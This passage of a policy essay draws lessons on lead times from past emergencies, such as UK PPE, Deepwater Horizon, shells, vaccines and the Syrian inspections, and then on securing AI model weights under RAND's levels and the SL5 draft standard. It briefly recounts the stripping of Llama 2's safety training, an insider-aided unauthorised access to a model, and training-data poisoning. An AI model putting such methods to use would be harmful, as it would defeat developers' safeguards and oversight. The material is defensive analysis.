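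The supply contracts were a reserve capacity in the sense used earlier, and officials had checked every six months that the suppliers could deliver. Officials activated the contracts on 31 January 2020, but the suppliers failed to deliver because every other country was trying to buy the same goods, largely from China. The suppliers might have been able to deliver if Britain had been their only customer facing an emergency.

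Lead times can change during a crisis, as they did for gowns. In June 2019, expert advisers recommended buying 20 million gowns. The board responsible discussed this in October and started the purchase in February 2020, and the first deliveries came later that month. If officials had ordered in the summer of 2019, they could have bought gowns in a calm market. By spring 2020 they were competing with buyers around the world, and senior staff at the bodies that commissioned local health services were ordering gowns on Amazon with their own credit cards.

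Hallett credits British officials with obtaining equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded, after they had lost time improvising a system. In *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the National Audit Office reported that the health department spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items between February and July 2020. At 2019 prices, they would have cost £2.5 billion. Hallett puts spending over the whole pandemic at about £14.9 billion, almost £10 billion of it wasted. The £10 billion paid above 2019 prices and the £10 billion of waste measure different things and probably overlap, so they should not be added together.

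Money helped less with distributing equipment, tracking it and sorting through suppliers' offers. England kept its stockpile in one warehouse in Merseyside, which one health official called "effectively a deep-freeze". Workers had to retrieve whole pallets, move them to distribution centres and break them up before anything could reach a hospital. Nobody had planned how to supply care homes or family doctors, and the eventual network, which the army helped to run, served some 58,000 places. Procurement staff could not easily see how much equipment hospitals had or how fast they were using it. There were too few trained buyers to sort through the many offers from companies and the public, and under pressure they set up a priority lane that favoured some well-connected suppliers. Hallett found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials, but the lane damaged public trust in the purchasing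 system, and further spending could not easily restore that trust.

In February 2016, British officials held an exercise about a MERS outbreak in England. One of the recommendations was a briefing paper on how South Korea had responded to MERS, but nobody completed it. No British exercise before COVID-19 rehearsed mass testing. In April 2025, five years after the pandemic began, the health department was still waiting a year between ordering gloves and receiving them.

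### The Deepwater Horizon well

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The rig sank two days later. Oil poured from the broken well about 1,500 metres below the surface, far beyond the reach of divers, and no tested device that could close the well was ready on shore. The US presidential commission on the disaster concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that neither the industry nor the government had been ready for a blowout at that depth.

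BP had a government-approved plan for oil spills in the Gulf. It listed walruses among the wildlife at risk, although none live there.

BP tried to make up for its lack of equipment with engineering. For about two weeks, crews used underwater robots to try to close the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well automatically. In early May they lowered a steel dome of almost 100 tons over the main leak, but icy crystals of gas and water clogged it. A tube inserted into the broken pipe caught a small share of the oil. From 26 to 28 May, engineers tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well at high pressure, but that also failed. In June they cut off the damaged pipe and fitted a looser cap, which collected much more oil but did not stop the flow.

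On 12 July, they installed a capping stack, a set of valves that makes a tight seal on top of the well. They closed it on 15 July, stopping the flow on the 87th day. A rig had started drilling a second well on 2 May to reach the first one deep underground, and BP used it to seal the first well permanently in September.

Manufacturing the stack took time, but the main constraint was designing a safe way to close this particular well, and poor measurement slowed that work. Engineers did not know what state the well was in, and they feared that closing it might force oil out through the surrounding rock, where nobody could control it. They also did not know how much oil was coming out. Official estimates started at 1,000 barrels a day and soon rose to 5,000, while the government's final estimate was more than 50,000. The commission thought that the low figures had probably hampered planning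 for the dome and especially for the top kill.

The government estimated that the well released 4.9 million barrels in total. By 2018, BP put its costs at about $65 billion. On 21 July 2010, six days after the flow stopped, four other oil companies committed $1 billion to a shared containment system. An interim version, including a capping stack, was ready in February 2011. Before companies could drill again in deep water, regulators made them show that they could contain a blowout. In 2012, regulators also ordered an exercise in which crews lowered a stack nearly 7,000 feet to a mock wellhead. The industry has since placed other stacks in Norway, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore.

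The exercise doesn't prove that the next spill will be short, because an undamaged mock wellhead is much easier to cap than a real one. But the cap has already been designed and built. The commission called BP's improvisation impressive but noted that the failure to anticipate a blowout had made it necessary. A ready-made cap could not have prevented the explosion or the first days of the spill, so comparing $1 billion with $65 billion exaggerates its value.

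### Artillery shells after February 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine greatly increased demand for 155-millimetre shells, the standard size for Western heavy artillery. In March 2023, Ukraine's defence minister told European governments that its forces were firing about 110,000 a month and needed 250,000. The United States was then making a small fraction of that number.

| Date | US output per month | Target at the time |
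|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | about 14,000 | none for a large increase |
| January 2023 | about 14,000 | 90,000 within two years |
| October 2023 | 28,000 | 100,000 by late 2025 |
| Autumn 2024 | about 40,000 | 100,000 by late 2025 |
| August 2025 | about 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |

Output had barely changed after almost a year of war. It then nearly tripled in under two years but stalled at about 40,000, far short of the original target, even though Congress had by then provided billions of dollars for new factories and equipment.

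A shell needs a forged steel body, explosive filling, a fuse and a propellant charge, so tripling the output of steel bodies achieves little without more explosives. The US had made no TNT for military use since 1986 and bought it abroad, largely from Poland. In November 2024, the army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky, which it expected to start production in 2028. New production lines for shell bodies in Texas also ran late. Such projects involve the dependent steps described in the previous section: land, permits, machines, trained workers and safety checks to prevent explosions.

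In March 2023, European Union governments promised Ukraine a million shells within 12 months. They delivered about half by the deadline and the full million around the end of 2024. The delay was only partly due to limited factory capacity. European companies were also exporting about 40 percent of their output to other customers under existing contracts.

The shell figures overstate the minimum lead time because some of the delay was a choice. Manufacturers had seen demand vanish after earlier wars and were reluctant to build new lines without long-term orders, which governments took months to place. The late shells were still useful because the war went on, and Ukraine partly made up for the shortage with cheap attack drones. A country that had built vast shell factories in 2015 would have been better prepared in 2022, though the war differed somewhat from the one it would have planned for.

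### Why spending more was not enough

The delays range from a few weeks for the American test to more than three years for the shells, so "slow to build" describes very different problems. Officials tended to count what was easiest to count, such as kits, masks, call handlers and finished shells, but the delay usually came from something they left out. Private laboratories needed permission to test, contact tracers needed data, engineers needed to know the condition of the well, and shell factories needed explosives.

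These emergencies illustrate several of the reasons for building capacity early. Britain could not go back and collect the usage data that its buyers needed in March 2020, just as an investigator cannot recover a log that nobody kept. The infections and the spilled oil could not be undone. The pandemic also lengthened lead times, because every government turned to the same suppliers at once. Borrowing people or equipment in an emergency, as planners often assume they can, works only if the lenders do not need them at the same time. AI testers on loan from a developer might well be unavailable during an accident at that developer.

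South Korea's advantage after MERS was mostly legal and organisational, and probably cheap compared with what Britain spent in 2020. Its case is also the closest to AI oversight, where the main product is reliable information. The oil well and the shells are weaker analogies because both required heavy physical equipment, while software can spread in minutes. The 87 days and three years they took are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI testing team would take to build.

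One could object that official inquiries only look at failures, so a collection of their reports will make late expansion seem normal. Major counterexamples include the development of COVID-19 vaccines and parts of the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Hindsight adds another bias, because investigators can nearly always find a neglected recommendation after a disaster, but they do not see all the recommendations about disasters that never happened. Hallett accepts that stockpiling for every possible pandemic would be disproportionate.

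Given this objection, the four cases cannot show how often emergency expansion fails, or that better preparation would have worked as well as the inquiries suppose. They can show how expansion fails, and the Korean comparison helps with this because South Korea faced the same virus in the same weeks. However, South Korea is a favourite example because it did well.

### High scores for preparedness

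A different objection is that countries that experts had rated as well prepared often did badly anyway. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which gave 195 countries scores out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The US scored 98.2 for detecting epidemics early, and the UK had the highest score for responding rapidly. South Korea was ninth overall.

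*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses among OECD countries* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the index's rankings with how 36 mostly rich countries fared early in the pandemic, and found a poor match. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between standard preparedness scores and either infection rates or death rates among the infected. Trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. If that relationship is causal, a government with excellent laboratories could still do badly because people ignore its advice.

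Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They argued that raw comparisons make well-prepared countries look worse than they should, because those countries tend to have older populations, which are more vulnerable to the virus, and to count their deaths more completely. When the researchers used excess deaths (those above the number expected in a normal year) and adjusted for age, countries with higher index scores had lower mortality. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, which is a reason for caution, but the adjustments are sensible.

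The dispute remains open. *The Lancet* study also used estimates of true infections and took account of age, so counting errors cannot explain the whole disagreement. The two teams measured different outcomes, and neither could test how the same countries would have fared with different preparation. Even in the favourable study, the United States had far more deaths than its top score predicted, and that exception may matter more here than the average result.

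An index built from public documents can more easily show that a country has a plan, a law or a laboratory network than whether they work under pressure. Britain's supply contracts passed checks every six months, and in a 2016 pandemic exercise its arrangements for buying critical care equipment, including ventilators, were described as "robust". Four years later, officials estimated that the country had 6,000 to 8,000 ventilators and might need at least 59,000. South Korea, by contrast, had already used its emergency approval procedure for two real diseases.

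## Emergencies in which capacity was expanded quickly, and what existed beforehand

Several emergencies seem to show that governments can build what they need once a crisis starts. Drug companies produced COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, faster than many experts had thought possible. American shipyards cut the average time to build a cargo ship by more than three quarters between January and November 1942. In 2008, central banks lent heavily within days of a bank's collapse. In 2013, inspectors reached Syria six weeks after a sarin attack. If most emergencies went this way, governments would have much less reason to build AI oversight early.

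### COVID-19 vaccines

On 15 May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to have the first doses of a vaccine ready by January 2021. According to the trade publication BioCentury, critics replied that nobody had ever discovered, tested, manufactured and won approval for a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years. The FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. In trials, both were about 95 percent effective.

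Moderna developed its COVID-19 vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes the early steps.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the virus's genetic sequence came out |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Researchers finish the design | 1 |
| 15 January | Production for human trials begins | 5 |
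| 16 March | The first volunteer gets a dose | 66 |
| 15 May | The government announces Warp Speed | 126 |
| 29 May | The second phase of trials begins | 140 |
| 27 July | The final, large trial begins | 199 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine | 343 |

Warp Speed started late in this sequence, but it sped up the rest. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to six vaccines that used three technologies. Companies normally run trials one after another, partly to limit their financial risk, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors. With the government sharing that risk, they overlapped the trials and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. One company took three weeks, instead of the usual six months, to review the data it needed before its final trial. *Saving millions of lives but some resources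 squandered*, a study of health research during the pandemic, identifies the extra money as a key factor because it paid for this overlap.

Caution about money therefore caused much of the usual lead time, and critics who extrapolated from earlier vaccines greatly overestimated the minimum time needed. Estimates of the lead time for AI oversight could also be too high, since most come from agencies working with ordinary budgets and urgency.

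The researchers could finish a design in a day because they had done the hard part years earlier, while working on MERS. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. Corbett's team already knew that two small changes would hold the spike in its original shape, which provokes a better immune response. They had also protected mice against MERS with a messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine, which gives cells instructions for making the spike. In January 2020 they used a computer to make the same two changes to the new virus's spike, without further experiments.

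The research behind the mRNA covid-19 vaccines had taken decades. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces the work on the spike protein's shape back to a failed vaccine for another respiratory virus in 1966. Scientists first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993 and in people in 2013. The US government spent at least $337 million on directly relevant research before the pandemic and $31.6 billion during it, but 92 percent of the pandemic spending went to buying doses. On research and development alone, it spent about seven times as much during the pandemic as before. The $337 million is a low estimate because it leaves out foreign and private money and a much larger group of NIH grants less directly related to the vaccines.

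Private investors had also been patient. BioNTech and Moderna had each spent heavily on research for about ten years without a product on the market, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*. In July 2020, the NIH merged four existing trial networks to create the organisation that enrolled volunteers, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NIAID launches clinical trials network to test COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (2020).

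Manufacturing had less to build on and fell behind. Warp Speed's chief adviser had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, about ten times too many. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million. GAO found shortages of skilled staff and of plants that could fill vials, and one factory waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. The first Americans outside the trials were vaccinated on 14 December 2020, the day the country's recorded deaths passed 300,000. The vaccines went on to save millions of lives, but they took 11 months to arrive, far longer than the warning time.

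The research behind RNA vaccines also needs continued support. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, 2026) warns that increased scrutiny of this funding could threaten decades of progress.

### Liberty ships

During the Second World War, the United States mass-produced Liberty ships, plain cargo ships that could each carry about 10,000 tons. Ships finished in January 1942 had taken an average of 241 days to build. By September the average was about 70 days, compared with the 105 assumed in the original contracts, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *More Liberty Ships* (1942). In November it was 56 days, according to the Northern Advocate's *Shipbuilding Record* (1942).

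Henry Kaiser's yard in Oregon was even faster, averaging 42 days in September. Its workers built large sections of each ship separately and joined them, which let many teams work at once. Kaiser told Time, "I didn't know whether it would work," when the yard set an earlier record of 48 days.

The January figure exaggerates the improvement because many of those ships were among the first that new yards and new workers had ever built. The yards had also started well before the United States entered the war in December 1941. According to *Relative Efficiency of Ship Yards Building Liberty Ships*, the Maritime Commission, the agency in charge, ordered 312 ships from nine yards between March and May of that year. The commission chose a British design because it was fairly easy to standardise and build. Britain had ordered 60 similar ships from American yards in December 1940. The design used an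 old-fashioned steam engine, so the yards did not have to compete with the navy for scarce turbines.

Orders then grew very quickly. In January 1942 the president set a target of 18 million tons of carrying capacity for 1942 and 1943 together, then raised it twice, to almost 27 million, according to the Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1943* (1943). The history site Naval Gazing (2021) explains that the commission's head doubted the existing yards could work any faster, so the commission added building berths, some of them at those yards. By June 1943, 81 yards were in virtually full operation.

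Some of this capacity was built almost from nothing. The New Zealand Herald's *Speedy Shipbuilding* (1942) reported that a yard in Richmond, California, which set a building record in April 1942, had been "a barren mud-flat" the year before. Kaiser had little experience with ships, but he had made his name organising huge construction projects such as roads and dams, and the country already had steel mills, engine makers and a finished design. Still, the new yard built ships faster than older ones.

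Shipbuilding also suited a crash programme better than most work does. Thousands of people can weld separate pieces of the same hull with little need to talk to each other, unlike the programmers in Brooks's example. The ships also did not have to be very good. Several broke in two, partly because their steel turned brittle in cold water, but a ship that lasted only a year still delivered several cargoes. A faulty test of an AI model, however, could be worse than no test if officials relied on the result.

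### The 2008 financial crisis

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, a giant insurer about to fail. On 18 September, the Fed let foreign central banks borrow another $180 billion to lend to their own banks.

The Fed needed no new law for any of this. In 1932, Congress had given it the power to lend to firms other than banks in an emergency. It had used that power in March 2008, for the first time since the Great Depression, to help rescue another investment bank, Bear Stearns. The dollar arrangements with foreign central banks dated from December 2007. The Fed also employed experienced traders and lawyers and could create the money it lent.

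The Treasury was less prepared. In April its officials had drafted a plan for rescuing banks, called "Break the Glass", but they needed Congress to fund it. They asked for $700 billion on 20 September. The House of Representatives voted the bill down on 29 September, stock prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. The Treasury then had to set up an office to spend the money. It had planned to buy the banks' bad assets, but pricing and buying them would have taken too long, so it bought shares in the banks instead and made the first payments on 28 October.

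Neither institution could quickly find out who owed what to whom. Banks and insurers had sold each other vast numbers of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a company defaults on its debts. They traded most of them privately, and no regulator held a full record. After Lehman failed, some people estimated that the sellers of insurance against its default would have to pay as much as $400 billion. In late October they paid about $5 billion, because most firms had both bought and sold this insurance and the payments largely cancelled out. A clearing company with records of part of the market had predicted roughly that figure, but only after weeks of alarm.

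In September 2009, the G20 group of large economies agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives contracts to central databases by the end of 2012. American dealers began reporting on the last day of that year, more than four years after Lehman Brothers failed. Regulators first had to write the rules, and thousands of firms had to describe their contracts in a common format. Legislators also had other reforms to pass, so a determined government could probably have set up reporting sooner, though hardly in the weeks when the data would have helped most.

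### Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. On 14 September, it agreed with Russia that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead, and on 27 September the UN Security Council endorsed the plan. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) arrived four days later, and the OPCW and the UN formally set up a joint mission in mid-October. By the end of that month, Syria had disabled all its declared equipment for making and mixing chemical weapons. The inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites and judged the other two too dangerous to reach.

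The joint mission was new, but it drew on the OPCW's inspectorate, which had existed since 1997. The OPCW had more than 100 trained inspectors, who had watched the United States, Russia and other countries destroy their stockpiles. A treaty set out what Syria had to declare. The UN supplied transport, security and people who knew how to work in a war zone.

Neither organisation had removed chemicals from a country in civil war before, and this work went more slowly. The last shipment left Syria in June 2014, more than four months after the deadline. No country wanted to destroy the most dangerous chemicals on its own soil, so the US destroyed them at sea aboard a cargo ship. US engineers had begun developing the portable equipment for this months before the August attack.

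The mission quickly removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its speed could not make up for Syria's incomplete declaration. The inspectors could check what Syria had declared much more easily than they could find what it had hidden. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. An inspectorate that depended on AI developers to list their own models would also have difficulty finding the models they left out.

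### Chatham House's comparison of three crises

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, also looks for patterns in past emergencies. It compares the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and the WannaCry attack of May 2017. WannaCry was malicious software that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom. It disrupted many British hospitals and cost the National Health Service (NHS) £92 million.

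In their view, four factors determine how far a crisis leads to effective governance:

- whether people see the event as a crisis that they share
- whether somebody has enough authority to act, and others accept it
- whether laws, forums or emergency procedures already exist for turning decisions into action
- whether the main players' interests line up well enough for reforms to last

The paper concludes that governance born of a crisis "works best when it leverages pre-existing institutions", technical expertise and monitoring systems. Its clearest example is the financial crisis, because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed. It also counts the British response to WannaCry as a success, but describes the global response to COVID-19 as improvised. It therefore argues for preparing AI institutions and agreements in advance.

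The evidence for this explanation is thin. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the cases partly to show different types of response (interventionist, networked and improvised), and they say they did not attempt a full audit. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors. The explanation also changes when they sum up why the response to the financial crisis succeeded. They again credit existing institutions and concentrated authority, but add that the crisis hurt all the major economies and had a cause that experts understood. These two additions are mostly features of the crisis, so preparation cannot guarantee them.

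COVID-19 is an awkward case for the finding because the World Health Organization had existed since 1948. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that it had no enforcement power and that governments had already weakened it. That is a fair description, but if only strong institutions count as existing, the finding becomes hard to disprove.

WannaCry is also an imperfect example. A lone security researcher stopped it on the first evening by registering a web address he had found in its code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which coordinated the response, was about seven months old. Some hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw in March, but many organisations, including parts of the NHS, had not installed it.

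Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, also addressed a somewhat different question, whether a crisis produces lasting rules and cooperation between countries. By that measure, COVID-19 was a failure. Here we are concerned with whether a capacity arrives in time to help, and the pandemic included both a failure, the American test kits, and a success, the fastest vaccine development in history. It therefore makes more sense to compare capacities than whole crises.

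A fairer test would start with a list of emergencies compiled by someone who didn't know how they ended, then count how often existing institutions failed and how often new ones succeeded. The successes described here cannot provide those numbers, since people remember them largely because they worked.

### Enlarging something and creating it

In these cases, responders generally moved within days or weeks when they could enlarge or redirect something that already worked, such as the Fed's lending or the OPCW's inspections. They were slower when they had to create something new, such as a record of derivatives or a way to ship nerve agent ingredients out of a war zone. Vaccine researchers applied their technology to a new virus within days, after decades spent developing it.

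The distinction often fails to predict the outcome, though. American factories were already making artillery shells in 2022, but enlarging their output took years. Britain's supply contracts for protective equipment failed when it activated them. Kaiser's shipyard at Richmond, by contrast, produced ships quickly despite being built from scratch.

Two of Operation Warp Speed's six vaccines used purified proteins, a technology that doctors had relied on for years in vaccines such as the one for hepatitis B. No licensed vaccine had used mRNA before, but the mRNA vaccines were ready sooner because manufacturers can make mRNA in weeks, whereas producing the cells and purified protein for a protein vaccine typically takes more than a year. At the end of January 2021, neither protein vaccine had FDA authorisation, and one had not started its final trial.

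The distinction between expanding a capacity and creating one is also too easy to apply after the fact. Someone could say that Kaiser only enlarged a construction business, or that the Treasury created a rescue fund from nothing, even though it already had a plan. Nearly everything has some predecessor, so a planner who wants to use the distinction has to decide before the crisis what would count as existing capacity.

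A better guide might be whether anyone has already completed the slowest step, at least for something similar. Researchers had done so for the spike protein and South Korea for test approvals, but the US had not secured enough explosives for its shells. Planners still need to know which step will be slowest. Warp Speed's managers did not know which vaccine technology would hold them up, so they paid for three at once.

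## Protecting model weights from theft

Engineers have already tried to identify which steps in protecting model weights would take longest. In March 2026, a group of them published a draft security standard that covers only the measures a company must plan years in advance. Weight security is therefore the easiest of the five oversight capacities to check against the lead-time test, although the timing estimates come mostly from people who want the work done.

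### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By contrast, generating about 750 words with a finished model cost less than half a cent. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights and may be possible to infer from them.

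The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish described how researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI misuse, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was weak and anyone could download it, but the same approach should work on a stolen model.

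A thief steals model weights by copying them, which leaves the originals in place. The developer may therefore not notice the theft, and the thief can make more copies before anyone responds. By 2024, RAND knew of one clear case and one arguable case in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly.

Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, and guessed where the model was. They then used it regularly, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic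 said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence that the intrusion had spread to its core systems.

Nobody reported that the group had copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore still find and close the route the group had used, and might learn from any logs what the group had asked for. It could have done neither if the group had taken the weights.

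The two kinds of loss can overlap, because someone with enough access can train an imitation on a model's answers. RAND counts this as a way to steal a model. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a Discord group could get into Mythos, China already had. That was speculation, but Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, and Lindner thought thousands of people there could probably access it.

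### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies. It then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level to match each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
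| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, constant supervision of visitors and staff |

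The higher levels call for independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that some defences will fail. RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins, and strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible for states but not for criminals, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

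RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, its highest security level, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but not about the top one. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state.

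If the second group is right, SL5 is unattainable. They have some evidence, since states have stolen from targets that had strong reasons to protect themselves. Ladish mentions China's theft of plans for the F-35 fighter, partly through less secure suppliers, and of 22 million US government personnel records. But an imperfect defence can still be useful, because even a strong state can mount only so many top-priority operations, and each extra barrier slows it down and increases its risk of discovery. RAND's definition of SL5 also requires only a system that could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations.

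It would be hard to know whether SL5 was working, though. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that saw no sign of theft for two years could not be sure that none occurred.

### What has to start years ahead

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), members of the SL5 Task Force, wrote the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The task force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, and its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Version 0.1 of the standard leaves out many necessary measures that a company could add later. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is designed mainly for an AI company that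 is close to automating its own research.

The draft gives no separate build time for each measure, so some of what follows about which ones can wait is inference.

**Shielded buildings.** Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that can reveal what they are processing. Thiergart and colleagues therefore adapt the rules that US intelligence agencies use for secure rooms. The adapted rules require the walls, floor and ceiling to form an unbroken enclosure, with radio shielding and filtered power lines. They forbid wireless devices and, with rare exceptions, windows. Machines that handle the weights must also sit in shielded cabinets that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power.

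Design, construction and inspection determine how long this takes. An operator might be able to install the cabinets in an existing hall, but enclosing a hall full of running machines would be much harder, because every pipe and cable passes through the shield. Under the draft, builders should include the shielding in the original construction as far as they can. Experts have not ruled out conversion, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo asks the US government to study which existing facilities it could convert.

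**Isolated networks.** SL5 uses one network inside another. Researchers do most of their work on the outer one, which has no connection to the internet. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which contain the protected models and the machines that run them. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how much data can leave per second.

If the weights occupy S bits and the cap is B bits per second, copying them out takes at least S/B seconds. The draft does not set B, so the numbers here are invented. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, in 27 minutes. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about six months, though the connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of ordinary text every second. The cap slows the theft even if nobody notices it. It does little to protect small secrets, such as a valuable training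 method that fits in a few lines of code.

An operator could probably add the cap to a finished data centre fairly quickly, but reorganising the work around it would take longer. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Engineers cannot write code interactively inside an enclave, and they must test and digitally sign every program before it goes in. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others expected them to fail and severely harm legitimate use.

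**Security features in chips.** In an ordinary AI server, a general-purpose computer called the host controls the AI chips, so an attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights. An SL5 chip would keep the host out of its protected memory, encrypt the data it exchanges with other chips, block unapproved code and resist physical tampering. Related features might also help countries verify compliance with AI agreements.

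Chip makers have to include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say the features take years to develop and that buyers must request them while the design can still change. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend partly on the host's processor to protect their memory. Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so the owner of a completed data centre would have to replace its most expensive equipment to get these features. The owner could instead run only programs that engineers have checked for leaks, both alone and in combination. That would not require the chip maker's help, but it might make the engineering considerably more complicated.

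**Staff vetting.** The draft sorts jobs into five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Every employee fills in a disclosure form similar to the one for US government clearances. For the top two tiers, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, depending on the tier.

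A company can vet people after its data centre is finished, but it has to find enough suitable people and investigate them lawfully. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor them. In the May 2025 talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), the task force's co-leader said that US clearance procedures were too slow for the AI industry, which relies heavily on foreign citizens it cannot easily replace. If vetting falls behind, the few people in the top tier will spend much of their time escorting everyone else.

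A spy can avoid a site's guards by tampering with a part in the supply chain before it is delivered. The draft requires companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, extend security terms to the suppliers' own contractors, and inspect critical parts using methods such as X-rays. Companies can put these measures in place only as fast as contracts, audits and purchasing cycles allow. An operator can inspect machines that are already running, but cannot go back and supervise their manufacture.

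Thiergart and colleagues also treat training data as a supply, because an attacker could plant material in it that makes a model misbehave later. They want incoming data held in a separate area until it has been screened. A company could set up that area fairly easily, but researchers do not yet know how to reliably detect material planted by a skilled attacker. More money might speed up that research, but nobody can reliably predict when it will be finished.

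### Holding SL5 in reserve

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to have the option of operating at Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, but does not want all of them to operate at that level now. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the activation time as three to six months from a company's decision. This is the clearest example of a reserve capacity in AI oversight. The buildings, chips, supplier contracts and vetted staff would already be in place, so activation would presumably consist of moving the models into the enclaves, cutting the outside connections and approving the software.

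Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US government lead a sprint of two to three years towards the same goal. After a feasibility study, the defence or energy department would support small prototype data centres that could run models but not train them from scratch. The government would then own full-scale centres and operate them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories. Nevo expects these centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. American intelligence and military hackers would also attack strategically important AI systems every quarter to test their defences.

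Such tests would be valuable because nobody has demonstrated the six-month figure, and because a reserve can pass routine checks and still fail, as Britain's contracts for protective equipment did.

Any reserve that protects against an irreversible loss can also be activated too late. If a company decides to activate SL5 only after it has trained a model and discovered that it is dangerous, the weights spend up to six months under weaker protection, and a thief needs to succeed only once. To avoid this gap, the company has to decide about six months before the dangerous model exists, based on a forecast. Nevo's prototypes could shorten the gap by housing, in an emergency, models that are found to need protection only after training.

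SL5 may arrive too late. The AI Futures Project's November forecast puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before the earliest date for SL5. The task force says on its page that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI automates AI research. If so, it will not be ready for the situation it is mainly meant for. Parts of it, especially the bandwidth caps and the vetting, could still be ready earlier.

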